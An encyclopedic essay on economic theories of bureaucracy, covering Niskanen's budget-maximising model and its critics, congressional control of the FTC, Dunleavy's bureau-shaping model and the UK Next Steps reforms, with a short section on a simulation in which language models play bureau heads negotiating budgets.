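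By the 1990s Niskanen had moved further, and in *A Reassessment* he called his original framework incomplete and in important respects wrong. He wanted to replace budget maximisation entirely with maximisation of the discretionary budget. He took from Breton and Wintrobe the point that officials who can move between agencies have less reason to enlarge the one they are in. Later research had also found only a weak link between salaries and budgets. He suspected that his years as a defence analyst had misled him, since military officers can win promotion only within their own service.

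Niskanen kept his old model as a special case for "zealots", Downs's word for officials devoted to their bureau's work. Zealots cut waste to produce more. Niskanen, who counted himself a zealot for efficiency, thought they usually lose to colleagues and politicians who would rather spend the spare money in other ways.

Niskanen also gave up the idea that a sponsor chooses between the bureau's offer and nothing. He admitted that, as a former budget official, he had known better. Talks usually start from a baseline, often last year's budget, and Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal had worked out the consequences. In the main example, if turning down the offer leaves the sponsor with last year's 50 units at their cost of $4,375, even a head who wants the largest budget can get the sponsor to accept only 116.7 units, not 166.7. This concession shrinks the predicted excess from two-thirds to one-sixth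 without changing the official's motives.

Niskanen kept the rest of his account of the bargain, including the bureau's better knowledge of its costs. But he now expected the bureau and the committee members who oversee it to share the surplus, since neither may keep it as personal income. The bureau spends some of it on things the members want, such as jobs and contracts in their districts, and in return they let it spend the rest as it pleases. He concluded that budgets are too large and waste is normal, but that output may be too low, rather than too high as he had first claimed.

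### Waste is harder to observe than size

The revised theory fits the common impression of government waste better than the original did, but it is harder to refute. Anyone can look up a bureau's budget, and sometimes count its output. To measure slack, a researcher also needs to know the lowest cost of producing that output. The Monkey Cage points out that the bureau has good reason to hide this figure, because revealing it would weaken next year's request. For given demand and costs, the original model also predicted a single output, 166.7 units in the example, whereas the revised one can fit anything from 83.3 to 166.7 with a suitable choice of the exponents β and γ. It therefore makes a firm prediction only if someone has measured officials' preferences separately.

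The revision makes it more useful to compare a bureau's unit costs with those of private firms. That comparison would not have tested the original model's main claim, but the revised theory predicts that the bureau's costs will be higher. In the example, a slack-seeking bureau spends $158 per unit, against $100 in a competitive industry. Equal costs would therefore count against the revised theory. Higher costs would support it only weakly, since rigid hiring rules or indifferent management could produce them without anyone seeking slack.

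Some economists have tried to avoid measuring slack by asking how economic growth changes what a bureau can extract from its sponsor. *Bureaucracy, inefficiency, and time* (Wyckoff 1990) describes this "back door" approach. John Cullis and Philip Jones assumed that bureau heads maximise their budgets and predicted that modern bureaus would waste nothing. They argued that as public services become more expensive relative to other goods, bureaus need all the money they can get to cover their costs. Migué and Bélanger predicted growing waste, because rising incomes increase the demand for public services and so the room for slack. In Niskanen's example, raising *a* from 200 to 400 increases slack from 29 to 42 percent of the budget for a head who values output and slack equally.

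Wyckoff built a more general model and agreed with Migué and Bélanger. He observed that slack is a small part of most budgets, so a sponsor can tolerate a given percentage increase in slack more easily than the same percentage increase in the whole budget. For example, raising the salaries of the Joint Chiefs of Staff by 10 percent is easier than raising the Pentagon's budget by 10 percent. But his prediction relies on national growth rates and assumes that officials' preference for slack relative to budget stays the same as both grow. He did not measure slack in any agency, so his result can't show whether Cullis and Jones were wrong about actual bureaus.

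Even a perfect measure of waste would not show who was responsible for it. Niskanen reasoned that if waste has been visible for years and no politician has acted, it probably serves some political purpose. Undiscovered waste is more likely to be the bureau's doing, but nobody knows how much of it there is. He admitted that he did not know how to state a testable hypothesis about how much waste is due to politicians and how much to the bureau.

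### Language models in the roles of bureau and committee

In November 2026, Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues published *PoliticalSim*, a simulation of elections and lawmaking in which large language models play all the parts. One stage uses the revised theory. A simulated legislature considers 100 fictional bills. When a committee approves a bill with a medium or high cost, a model playing the head of a bureau negotiates with a model playing the committee's chair over how much of the programme to provide and for what budget. The bureau knows the true cost of each quantity and the most the committee would pay for it. The chair knows what each quantity is worth to the committee but can't check the bureau's cost figure. If they don't agree within five rounds, the programme gets no money.

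The prompt tells the bureau's head that promotion depends on the quantity of service delivered, that leftover money can go on better offices, extra specialist staff, travel and research, and that the two "matter about equally to you". In the formula this means β = γ, so a head able to make a single all-or-nothing offer would choose 4/3 (about 1.33) times the quantity that is best for the committee at the true cost.

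| Model | Negotiations ending in agreement | Average quantity, relative to the committee's best |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 70% | 0.97 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 1.45 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 73% | 1.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 0.17 |

Gpt-oss-20b came closest to 1.33, though its bureau most often asked for just the committee's best quantity, and next most often for about twice as much. Gemma's bureau opened at around twice the committee's best quantity and was bargained down. Onami and colleagues say its agreements settled near 1.33, which is hard to reconcile with the average of 1.89 they report. Llama's bureau asked for almost nothing. The benchmark is also loose, because the simulated chair could make counter-offers, so a perfectly calculating bureau might have ended up somewhere else. These ratios measure output, not how much slack the bureaus kept.

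Niskanen and his critics disagreed about what officials want, and the simulation can't help settle that, because its designers specified the officials' aims in the prompt. It tests whether a language model given a set of aims will bargain in the way that best serves them. The four models had the same instructions, yet Gemma's average was eleven times Llama's, so the differences come from the models and not from anything about bureaus. All four are small models that anyone can download, far weaker than the best systems of late 2026. A stronger model might well reach 4/3, but that would be evidence of its skill at bargaining and algebra, not of how a civil servant with the same opportunities would behave.

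## The view that legislatures and executives hold the power

Niskanen's bureau gets its way because its sponsor doesn't know what the bureau's output costs. Breton and Wintrobe, whose account of monitoring Niskanen later drew on, replied that a sponsor can pay to find out. Their core argument, as Spencer (1980) reports it in *Outside Information and the Degree of Monopoly Power of a Public Bureau*, is that if knowledge of costs were free, the sponsor would replace any official who failed to supply the right output as cheaply as possible, and officials' own preferences would not matter. Since that knowledge isn't free, the sponsor has to decide how much to buy.

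Suppose the slack-seeking bureau of the previous section is keeping $5,208, an audit costs $500, and each audit recovers half of the remaining slack. The first audit recovers $2,604, the second $1,302 and the third $651. A fourth would recover only $326, so the sponsor stops there and the bureau keeps the remaining $651. If an audit cost $3,000, the sponsor would order none and would be as helpless as Niskanen supposed. On this view, some waste survives even under a sensible sponsor, and the amount depends on how much it costs to find.

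### A bluff that is hard to carry off

Even a sponsor that buys no audits may doubt what the bureau tells it. In Niskanen's main example, the bureau has to convince the sponsor that every smaller order would cost at least as much as it is worth in order to sell 166.7 units for $19,444.

| Units | Worth to the sponsor | True least cost | True cost per unit | Cost per unit the bureau must claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
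| 50 | $8,750 | $4,375 | $87.50 | $175 |
| 100 | $15,000 | $10,000 | $100 | $150 |
| 150 | $18,750 | $16,875 | $112.50 | $125 |
| 166.7 | $19,444 | $19,444 | $116.67 | $116.67 |

The true cost per unit rises with the size of the order, but the bureau has to claim a cost that falls and matches the sponsor's own valuation at every quantity. Spencer doubted that sponsors would believe this. She showed that a sponsor can escape by demanding a price per unit and choosing the quantity itself. It needs to know only that some price exists at which it would willingly buy and the bureau could cover its costs. As under Thompson's unit price, a bureau head who wants the largest budget then sells 100 units at their true cost of $100 each, and the sponsor keeps $5,000 of surplus. A head who wants slack quotes $150 and sells 50, like a private monopolist. Spencer concluded that output would more often be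 too low than too high.

Friedman argues, like Migué and Bélanger, that officials want spare money rather than a large budget. In his example, an official who has $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms is worse off than one who has $1 million and no duties. Officials who want spare money have to tell a riskier lie than those who want a large budget. An official who wants a large budget tells the truth about the cost of the 166.7 units she delivers and lies only about the cost of quantities that nobody orders. One who wants spare money has to claim that 83.3 units cost $13,194 when they could cost $7,986, and an auditor who goes through her accounts may notice the travel and extra assistants that the difference pays for.

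### What happens when the sponsor hides its demand

Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, gave the sponsor an active role. They kept Niskanen's demand and cost lines and his budget-seeking official, but pointed out that his legislature tells the bureau the most it would pay for every quantity and then lets the bureau choose the quantity, which no sensible buyer would do. In their model, a legislative committee makes the final decision itself. It knows nothing about the shape of the bureau's costs, so it pays the same price for every unit.

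In the version most favourable to the committee, it keeps its own demand secret and makes the bureau go first:

1. The committee asks how many units the bureau would supply at each possible price.
2. At any fixed price, more units mean a bigger budget. A head who wants the largest budget therefore offers as many units as the price will pay for: 20 at $80, 100 at $100, 140 at $110. Her answers trace out the bureau's true average cost, c + dQ, although nobody has forced her to be honest.
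3. The committee picks the price and quantity that suit it best.

The committee's gain is the value of the output minus what it pays. Because the price just covers the bureau's costs, this gain is B − TC, the same expression as the slack in the previous section, and it is largest at the same output. With Niskanen's figures, the committee pays $95.83 each for 83.3 units and gains $5,208. The slack-seeking bureau kept the same $5,208 for itself because it made an all-or-nothing offer. Who gains therefore depends on who makes the offer and what each side knows about the other, not only on officials' motives.

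| Who sets the terms | What the head wants | Output | Budget | Sponsor's gain | Bureau's slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau makes an all-or-nothing offer | Budget | 166.7 | $19,444 | $0 | $0 |
| Bureau makes an all-or-nothing offer | Slack | 83.3 | $13,194 | $0 | $5,208 |
| Bureau names a unit price, knowing demand | Budget | 100 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Bureau names a unit price, knowing demand | Slack | 50 | $7,500 | $1,250 | $3,125 |
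| Sponsor hides demand and picks a unit price | Budget | 83.3 | $7,986 | $5,208 | $0 |
| Sponsor hides demand and picks a unit price | Slack | 62.5 | $6,641 | $3,906 | $977 |

Miller and Moe put the ideal output at 83.3 units because they counted every dollar the bureau spends as a cost to society. Niskanen put it at 100 because he also counted what suppliers gain.

Hiding its demand from a budget-seeking bureau is worth only $208 to the committee here. Nearly all of the committee's gain comes from paying by the unit. Secrecy matters much more when demand is high. If a is 400, a budget-seeking bureau that knows the committee's demand sells it 200 units at $200 each, and the committee gains $20,000. If the bureau doesn't know the demand, the committee gets 216.7 units at about $129 each and gains about $35,200.

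Secrecy can also defeat an all-or-nothing offer. The thesis *The sponsor strikes back* concludes that a sponsor does better by understating its demand, either by deceiving the bureau or by publicly committing itself to a lower figure. In the main example, a sponsor that convinced the bureau its *a* was 137.5 instead of 200 would be offered 83.3 units for $7,986. Miller and Moe's secretive committee gets the same bargain, and no other false value of *a* would leave the sponsor better off.

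A committee has difficulty hiding how much it values a bureau's service. Miller and Moe noted that every budget it approves reveals something about what it values, while the bureau's costs can stay hidden for years. A member who wants more of the service can also leak the committee's position. In the committee's favour, elections and new members keep changing what it wants, and it decides what information the bureau must hand over and in what form. Miller and Moe thought a flat price per unit protected the committee more reliably because it works without secrecy. Their example was the choice of aircraft to support ground troops. Each candidate had a unit price, such as $4.6 million for the Harrier, and the committee could order as many as it liked.

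Miller and Moe's practical advice runs against most budget reform. They opposed the programme budgeting that McNamara's Pentagon pioneered, and zero-based budgeting, in which agencies justify their whole budget afresh each year. Their reason was that systems that make politicians spell out their aims also reveal to the bureau what the sponsor would pay. The advice is sound only where a committee can count what it is buying. A diplomatic service's work is hard to count, so a committee that refuses to discuss what it values in that work will probably get a worse service.

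### Committees that want more

Critics asked why a legislature would tolerate the kind of bureau Niskanen described. He replied that the lawmakers who care most about a service tend to sit on the committee that oversees it, and that the committee presents the full legislature with a single proposal.

Miller and Moe worked out the consequences for a legislature divided into three equal groups that pay equal taxes. In their most lopsided case, one group accounts for two-thirds of the legislature's demand for the first unit, a middle group for one-third, and the last group for none. The high-demand group runs the committee but needs the middle group's votes, which it can get for any proposal that leaves the middle group no worse off. The committee can therefore push output up to 166.7 units, the same as Niskanen's result. On Niskanen's figures, the high-demand group gains $11,111, the middle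 group breaks even, and the last group, which would rather not have the service, loses $11,111. Hiding demand from the bureau no longer reduces output, because the committee wants the extra units as much as the bureau does, and competition between bureaus doesn't reduce it either.

In this account, the bureau is still too big, as Niskanen predicted, but the cause is a group of lawmakers who benefit from its size. A reform that changed only the bureau's incentives would leave that group in place.

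The prediction also depends heavily on its assumptions. If the middle group has only a fifth of the demand, it will vote for no more than 60 units, well below the efficient amount by anyone's measure. If its share is below an eighth, it votes against every proposal. Lawmakers can avoid this shortage by trading votes across programmes, which may turn it back into an excess. Miller and Moe observed that much of the research on Congress described its appropriations committees as frugal, so the kind of committee Niskanen had in mind may not be typical.

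Officials can also influence who their sponsors are. In *Political Control and the Power of the Agent*, Moe (2006) argues that scholars have treated information as the only source of bureaucratic power and overlooked the power public employees gain by voting and campaigning in the elections that choose their superiors. A school board that owes its seats to teachers' votes has reason not to oppose the schools it oversees.

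### How sponsors keep control

A legislature can influence an agency through more than annual budget negotiations. Public hearings are the most visible method, but Weingast and Moran argue in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* that they are the least used because they are expensive. Legislatures hold them in reserve as a punishment. Most of the time, appropriations subcommittees reward agencies that serve their members' constituents, committee staff informally monitor agencies, and senators influence appointments before the President announces a nominee.

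Lawmakers can also rely on other people to monitor agencies. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared this in 1984 to relying on fire alarms instead of police patrols. A company or campaign group that an agency has harmed will complain to its representative, who needs to look into only the cases that somebody cares about. This takes lawmakers little effort, but it works badly when the people harmed are scattered or don't know they are being harmed. Taxpayers, for example, rarely complain about a department's travel budget.

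Spending rules are a steadier form of control. Lewis explains in *Political Control and the Presidential Spending Power* that Congress usually grants a lump sum for each budget account, and some accounts run to billions of dollars. An agency may not move money between accounts unless a statute allows it. It has more freedom within an account, though committees often require notice of changes and increasingly ask for a spending plan after the appropriation has passed. Much of the detail on how agencies should spend the money is in committee reports, which have no legal force. Agencies mostly comply anyway, because they will ask the same people for money again within a year. Committees have punished agencies that didn't comply by cutting their favourite programmes or the offending official's staff.

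An agency that goes months without a hearing may therefore be free of Congress's control or thoroughly under it. Weingast and Moran made this point against scholars who had interpreted congressional inactivity as neglect, and they needed another kind of evidence to tell the two cases apart.

### The Federal Trade Commission

They found it at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law. In the 1970s the FTC sued oil companies and cereal makers, investigated undertakers and used-car dealers, and tried to restrict television advertising aimed at children. In 1979 Congress held angry hearings and began to curb its powers. Many people took the FTC for the prime example of an agency out of control.

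Weingast and Moran argued that the commission had been doing what its Senate subcommittee wanted, and that the subcommittee had then changed. After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it before. Weingast and Moran measured what senators wanted using the scores out of 100 that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group, gives each senator. These scores alone correctly predicted 82 percent of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1977 and 1979, the subcommittee's average score fell from 57 to 26, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38.

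Their statistical test compared the scores with the mix of cases the FTC brought from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, a larger share of cases came under the Truth in Lending Act, a consumer law, and a smaller share came under older laws on fur and wool labelling and under the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses. They concluded that the FTC responded closely to its subcommittee and published the full model and tests in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983).

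In *Regulatory Policymaking at the Federal Trade Commission*, Muris (1986) disagreed with Weingast and Moran about how much control Congress had, and they replied in *Congress and Regulatory Agency Choice* (1986). According to the entry *Weingast and Moran* on Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes, their original statistics had serious problems, and Randall Calvert later worked with them to redo the statistics.

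Terry Moe, Miller's co-author, criticised the study in 1987. According to Wikisum's summary of his article, *Moe*, the FTC had long been a place where politicians found jobs for their supporters. After a damning report by Ralph Nader's consumer campaigners, President Nixon appointed two chairmen in succession who dismissed those employees and turned the agency into an active regulator. Many in Congress resisted because they were losing jobs to hand out. Moe also doubted that Congress's means of controlling agencies are as effective as they look, because a budget cut is ill-suited to punishing an agency that enforces a law too little, new legislation is hard to pass, and the President makes the appointments.

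Moe's account of Nixon's role weakens the case for congressional dominance, but it doesn't revive Niskanen's model, because it attributes control to the president rather than to the bureau. The data cover only thirteen years of one agency's cases, and support for consumer protection grew through much of that period, which could have influenced both senators and commissioners. The estimates also stop in 1976, so the dramatic turnover of 1977 illustrates the theory but wasn't used to test it. Finally, the study measured which laws the FTC enforced, and a subcommittee could control that closely while still paying far too much for the enforcement.

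### The President and the staff cuts of 2025 and 2026

Presidents influence spending after Congress has voted the money. OMB releases appropriated funds to agencies in instalments, and political appointees then decide much of how the money is used. Lewis used a 2014 survey of federal executives in more than 200 agencies to find where this influence is strongest. Presidents had more say in agencies that carried out their priorities, shared their views, or had been designed by Congress to be open to presidential direction.

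The law does limit a President who wants to spend less. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the President may delay spending within the fiscal year but must ask Congress to cancel it. If Congress does not agree within 45 days of session, the agency must release the money. Lewis describes a grey area, however. An agency that is slow to hire inspectors will spend less on inspection even though nobody has formally withheld money.

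The Trump administration showed that a President can shrink the federal workforce substantially without Congress passing a law that orders reductions on that scale. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, reported in November 2025 that about 317,000 people had left the federal workforce that year and about 68,000 had joined. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose count includes postal workers, initially estimated that federal employment in January 2026 was 327,000, or 10.9 percent, below its October 2024 peak. Many of those who left had accepted an offer to resign but stay on the payroll for some months.

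These figures are hard to reconcile with the view that agencies can protect their own size. Whatever the heads of the shrinking agencies wanted, they could not keep their staff once the President had decided to cut them. But Niskanen's theory is about something narrower, the yearly exchange of a budget for an output whose costs the sponsor doesn't know. A President can cut a workforce by a tenth without learning what any of its work costs or is worth, and a resignation offer removes whoever accepts it, whether or not they were needed. The figures therefore can't show whether the agencies had been too large. They also don't measure budgets, since most federal money goes on benefits, contracts and grants, and an agency can replace an employee with a contractor. Finally, they describe an exceptional effort by one administration, and agencies might still get what they want in ordinary years.

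### What agencies can still keep to themselves

In 2012 it came out that the National Weather Service had illegally moved money between accounts to cover shortfalls in its basic forecasting. Lewis recounts that investigators learned of the transfers only from an anonymous tip to a hotline. Congress had rules and the power to punish violations, but it had not known about these.

A sponsor with every advantage except knowledge of costs still has to pay for the truth. Claar (1998), in *An Incentive-Compatibility Approach to the Problem of Monitoring a Bureau*, starts from a remark by the economist Dennis Mueller that an all-or-nothing offer gives the bureau great power, "a fact that presumably occurs to the sponsor". Claar's bureau wants slack and has the same cost for every unit. It reports that cost, and the sponsor then sets the price, the quantity and a lump-sum payment or charge by a rule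 it has announced in advance. The best rule pays

P = θ + F(θ)/f(θ)

where θ is the reported cost, F(θ) is the probability the sponsor had given to a cost that low or lower, and f(θ) is the density of its beliefs at θ.

Suppose the sponsor has the demand line of the main example and thinks that a unit is equally likely to cost anything from $60 to $120. The mark-up is then the claimed cost minus $60. A bureau that truthfully claims a cost of $100 receives $140 a unit, sells 60 units and, after a lump-sum charge of $1,600, keeps $800. If it claimed $110, the sponsor would order only 40 units and the bureau would keep $700, the same as if it claimed $90. The bureau therefore does best by reporting its true cost, but the sponsor gives up $800 and goes without 40 units that it would have bought at that cost. Only better information beforehand reduces these losses, which leads back to Breton and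 Wintrobe's audits.

Agencies also know more than their funders about things other than costs. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) models a treasury that sets a programme's budget on the advice of the agency running it. The agency knows local conditions, such as whether it could find enough staff, and the treasury doesn't. Both see a public forecast of the economy. The agency always wants a somewhat larger budget than the treasury, and the gap widens when the forecast is good, because a bigger programme is easier to defend in a boom.

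The treasury knows this and discounts what it hears, so precise advice is not credible. Vague advice can be, because an agency that exaggerated would have to jump a whole category and might end up with more than even it wanted. Let local conditions run from 0 to 1, and let the gap between the two sides' preferred budgets be μ on the same scale. The agency can credibly distinguish j categories only if

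μ < 1/[2j(j − 1)]

At a gap of 0.05, the treasury can learn which of three ranges conditions fall in: below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47. A more favourable economic forecast that raised the gap to 0.1 would leave two ranges, divided at 0.3, and with a gap above 0.25 the treasury would learn nothing. The treasury therefore gets its least informative advice when the economy looks strongest, which is also when agencies most want to expand.

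Jain and Roy find that the treasury can sometimes improve matters by publishing a vaguer forecast, without harming its own planning if it keeps the detailed one to itself. The gains they calculate are modest and come from a stylised model with no data from real agencies. But the idea is close to Miller and Moe's secretive committee, in that a sponsor can get more out of an agency by controlling what the agency knows, even though it still can't make the agency tell it everything.

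## The view that senior officials shape their work instead of its budget

Niskanen and most of his critics treated a bureau as one person. The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy started from the fact that a bureau has many officials, who want different things. He made this argument in an article, *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (1985), and later in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991). Britain's 47 government departments had more than 800 officials in their top three ranks in 1980, or about 17 per department. If no one person controls a department, its request for money depends on what each of these officials finds worth doing.

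Dunleavy concluded that senior officials care more about the kind of work they do than about the size of the budget. He used the term "bureau-shaping" for their efforts to improve that work. Dollery and Hamburger (1995), in *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy*, write that Dunleavy set out to demolish the public choice view of bureaucracy but produced another public choice model. In his model, officials are as self-interested as they are in Niskanen's, and governments still rely on agencies for information about costs.

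### Why senior officials may not push for more money

A larger budget benefits an agency's staff whether or not they helped to win it. The economist Mancur Olson had used this kind of problem to analyse why people join interest groups, and Dunleavy applied the same reasoning to officials. An official will campaign for a larger budget only if

p × b > c

b is her personal gain from growth, minus any trouble it would bring her, p is the probability that her effort decides the outcome, and c is the burden of making that effort. She bears c even if she fails, so p does not reduce it.

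Suppose a flood-protection agency has 480 junior and middle-ranking staff and 20 senior officials. Another $5 million for staffing would be worth $4,000 to each of the 480, through safer jobs and better chances of promotion, and $2,000 to each senior official, who has few promotions left to win. Together they would gain nearly $2 million. But a junior official with one chance in 10,000 of affecting the decision has an expected gain of 40 cents, which is too little to make pushing for the money worthwhile. The director might have one chance in four, which makes her expected gain $500. If preparing and defending the bid would take weeks that she values at $10,000, she won't push for it either.

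The weak point in this argument is c. Preparing budget bids is part of a director's job, and Niskanen noted that sponsors rely on her for new proposals. If a director who asks for nothing looks lazy, she may lose less by asking than by keeping quiet.

### Four kinds of budget

Dunleavy also complained that Niskanen used the word "budget" in two senses. When he explained how officials behave, he mostly meant money that the agency itself spends. When he explained the growth of the state, he usually meant all the money the agency is responsible for, including what it passes on to other public bodies. Shaw, in *Shaping Bureaucratic Reform Down-Under*, sets out the four budgets that Dunleavy distinguished:

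- The core budget pays for the agency's own running costs, such as wages and rent.
- The bureau budget is the core budget plus what the agency pays to the private sector, including contracts with firms and benefits to individuals.
- The programme budget adds money that the agency is responsible for but other public bodies spend.
- The super-programme budget adds money that other public bodies raise themselves but spend under the agency's control.

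The flood agency's accounts might look like this.

| Item | Amount | Running total | Who gains most if the item grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff, offices and equipment | $50m | Core budget: $50m | The agency's junior and middle-ranking staff |
| Contracts with building firms | $150m | Bureau budget: $200m | The firms, and the managers who choose and supervise them |
| Grants to local councils | $250m | Programme budget: $450m | Council staff |
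| Councils' own spending on flood walls that the agency must approve | $100m | Super-programme budget: $550m | Council staff, though the agency's senior officials gain some influence |

If the agency won another $45 million and passed it all to the councils, its programme budget would grow by a tenth, but it would have no new posts. Its senior officials would still have to justify the money to the finance ministry and answer for any flood wall that collapsed. Dollery and Hamburger explain that officials gain mostly from the core and bureau budgets, but their effort in arguing for money goes mainly into the programme budget, which politicians and the public watch most closely. Dunleavy therefore expected officials to push hardest for bigger budgets where the core budget makes up most of the programme budget, and he classified agencies accordingly.

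| Type of agency | What it does | Core budget as a share of programme budget |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Provides a service with its own staff | Large |
| Regulatory | Limits or controls what people, firms or other agencies do | Large |
| Transfer | Pays money to individuals or firms | Very small |
| Contracts | Draws up and manages contracts with private firms | Small |
| Control | Passes money to other public bodies | Small |

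He also had categories for agencies that collect taxes, sell services or supply other parts of government. These mostly have large core shares.

### What senior officials want instead

In Dunleavy's account, senior officials would rather advise ministers on new policy than run a large organisation. They like small groups of colleagues, wide discretion and an office close to the seat of government. An official can find such work by changing jobs, without anyone else's cooperation. *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall* (Marsh, Smith and Richards, 2000) lists five ways in which senior colleagues can also reshape their agency: reorganising it, changing how its staff work, renegotiating its relations with outside partners, competing with other agencies, and handing routine and troublesome work to a separate body or a contractor. A better agency is a shared gain too, but only among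 a few senior people, each of whom has some real influence over the result.

Suppose the flood agency's senior officials moved the contracts, the grants and most of the staff to a new body with its own budget. Their programme budget might fall from $450 million to $10 million, but they would spend their days on policy. Officials would fight this plan under Niskanen's model but welcome it under Dunleavy's. Dunleavy's model would therefore explain why many senior British officials went along with cuts and privatisation in the 1980s.

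Dunleavy's evidence that work can improve as budgets fall came from British public housing. In 1966–67, at the height of the building boom, councils' own architects designed half of new homes. By 1973 the programme had halved, but they designed 75 percent of it. In Birmingham, architects who had spent the late 1960s drafting and supervising contracts went back to designing most of the city's housing. The cut made their jobs more interesting, although they had not asked for it.

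He also cited figures showing that American federal employment had shifted toward higher grades. The share of employees in the bottom four of eighteen grades fell from 40 percent in 1959 to 21 percent in 1978, and the share in the top five rose from 6.5 to 14 percent, while total federal employment grew by only about a tenth. Bureau-shaping would produce this pattern, but so would office machines that replaced clerks, or managers who promoted people to pay them more.

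### What follows for a regulator

A regulator has much less money to pass on. On Dollery and Hamburger's figures for Australia in 1991–92, running costs made up 97 percent of non-capital spending by regulatory and taxing agencies, but less than 4 percent by transfer agencies. An extra $5 million for a regulator therefore goes almost entirely on its own posts, pay and equipment. On Dunleavy's model, senior officials are more likely to seek a bigger budget in a regulator than in an agency that mainly passes money on, so he and Niskanen disagree least about regulators. The same would apply to an AI oversight body that spent its money mainly on its own staff.

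Regulators can also expand without asking their sponsors for much money, because the firms they regulate bear many of the costs. A new reporting rule might cost firms $50 million a year and the regulator almost nothing. Senior officials who want interesting work could keep the rule-writing and the difficult cases, and require firms to hire private auditors for routine inspections. A flat budget is therefore poor evidence that a regulator's reach is not growing.

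### The Next Steps agencies

The main test of Dunleavy's model is a British reform. In 1988 the Efficiency Unit, which worked for Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, published a report known as *Next Steps*. It proposed that departments keep control of policy and move services such as benefit payments into executive agencies. According to *The Executive Agency Revolution in Whitehall* (James, 2003), each agency had its own budget, performance targets set by its parent department, and a chief executive recruited through open competition. Staff generally remained civil servants, and ministers could take the work back. According to *The 'Next Steps' agency model in UK central government 1988-1998* (James, 2001), the government had created 155 agencies by 1998, and 65 percent of civil servants worked in them.

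This looks like what Dunleavy's officials would want. James compared Dunleavy's bureau-shaping model with a "public interest" explanation, in which politicians and officials wanted better and cheaper services. He used interviews, government accounts, a census of 173 agencies and a detailed study of the Benefits Agency, which paid social security. His conclusions are in the last chapter of his book, James (2003), *The Perspectives, Findings about Practice and the Future Use of Executive Agencies*. On average, 70 percent of a department's senior officials ended up in the parent department rather than its agencies. By 2001, 57 percent of all civil servants worked in agencies. The bureau-shaping model had suggested a share between half and three-quarters, and the public interest explanation had suggested 95 percent. The government's administrative spending rose by 17 percent in real terms between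 1988 and 2001. The Benefits Agency's concentration on its own targets also damaged the flow of information to its department.

James judged that bureau-shaping fitted this record better, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. A higher proportion of staff are senior in policy work than in paying benefits, so almost any reform that separated the two would have left most senior officials in the departments. We also can't infer anyone's motives from disappointing savings, since well-meant reforms often fail.

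James's stronger evidence is how senior officials responded when politicians demanded better management of services. They could have become hands-on managers of their existing departments, but they passed the work to agencies. He thought they did so partly because policy work interested them and partly because they believed this was the best way to make policy.

### Did ministers or officials drive the reform?

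Between 1996 and 1998, Marsh and colleagues interviewed 77 serving and retired senior officials from four departments, about two-thirds of whom had worked in Whitehall both before and after 1988. None thought that permanent secretaries, the civil servants who run departments, had gained a larger role in policy, while more than 80 percent thought that permanent secretaries did more management. One permanent secretary recalled that policy took up about half of his time before the reform and less than 30 percent afterwards, and he welcomed the change. Officials several ranks lower now did much of the policy work.

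The interviewees credited the reform to politicians. A committee had recommended something similar in 1968, but civil servants resisted, and ministers did not insist until Thatcher did twenty years later. Even then, some officials in the Home Office opposed turning the prison service into an agency, because they regarded prisons as central to the department's work and feared losing posts there.

Dunleavy (2019), in *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, criticises early models of bureaucracy for assuming "woefully uninformed" politicians. His critics accuse him of leaving politicians out. The economist Alan Peacock had made a similar point about applying Niskanen's model to Britain, where it is a minister who asks the Treasury for a department's money.

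James had already called Dunleavy's original model inadequate for explaining Next Steps. In his revised version, politicians' dissatisfaction triggers the change and officials choose its form. He also gave a large role to officials in the Efficiency Unit, whose careers depended on inventing reforms that departments would carry out. His position is closer to his critics' than the tone of the dispute suggests. Marsh and colleagues identify Peter Kemp as the driving force behind Next Steps, and Kemp was himself a senior civil servant, though he had the Prime Minister's full support.

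### What counts as evidence of a preference

Dunleavy offered no evidence that officials want what he listed. Vivien Lowndes, another political scientist, complained that he called these values common in administrative sociology without citing any of it. Dunleavy relied on budget figures and did not interview officials. If researchers infer that officials prefer policy work because their departments shed other work, they can't then use that preference to explain why departments shed it. Surveys of officials are a separate way to check what they want.

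Keith Dowding and James defended the model in *Analysing Bureau-Shaping Models* (2004). They argued that officials' actions are a better guide to their preferences than what they tell interviewers, and that senior officials would have had even more management to do without the agencies. Marsh, Richards and Smith replied in *Understanding and Explaining Civil Service Reform* (2004) that people often do things they don't want to do, and that nobody could falsify the claim about what would have happened without agencies. They have a point about actions, since an official who sets up an agency on the Prime Minister's orders reveals little about her own wishes. But the claim about management is testable in principle. Departments created agencies at different times, so a researcher could compare how permanent secretaries spent their time in departments that had agencies and in those that didn't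 yet.

Budget figures could also settle part of the argument. According to Marsh and colleagues, the model predicts that officials will protect core budgets and let programme budgets shrink, but core budgets had been cut by the mid-1990s. James's own figures don't support the model either. Total government spending rose by 32 percent in real terms from 1988 to 2001, nearly twice as fast as administrative spending. But the administrative total includes the agencies' costs, so it can't show how well senior officials protected their own offices.

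### Tests in New Zealand and Australia

Officials' wishes are easier to see when two departments respond differently to the same plan. Shaw studied such a case in New Zealand, where a coalition government decided in 1996 to merge the offices that paid benefits with those that helped people find work. He interviewed 22 ministers and officials and examined the two departments' budgets.

The Department of Social Welfare behaved as Dunleavy would predict. Its managers had for years wanted to give up running services, and they argued strongly for the merger. The department had 5,980 staff in 1997, but by late 1999 it had become a policy ministry with fewer than 200, and its core budget made up almost all of its spending. The Department of Labour fought to keep its employment service because its leaders thought that policy advice would suffer without information from the people doing the work.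 It lost the service and 1,294 of its 2,196 staff.

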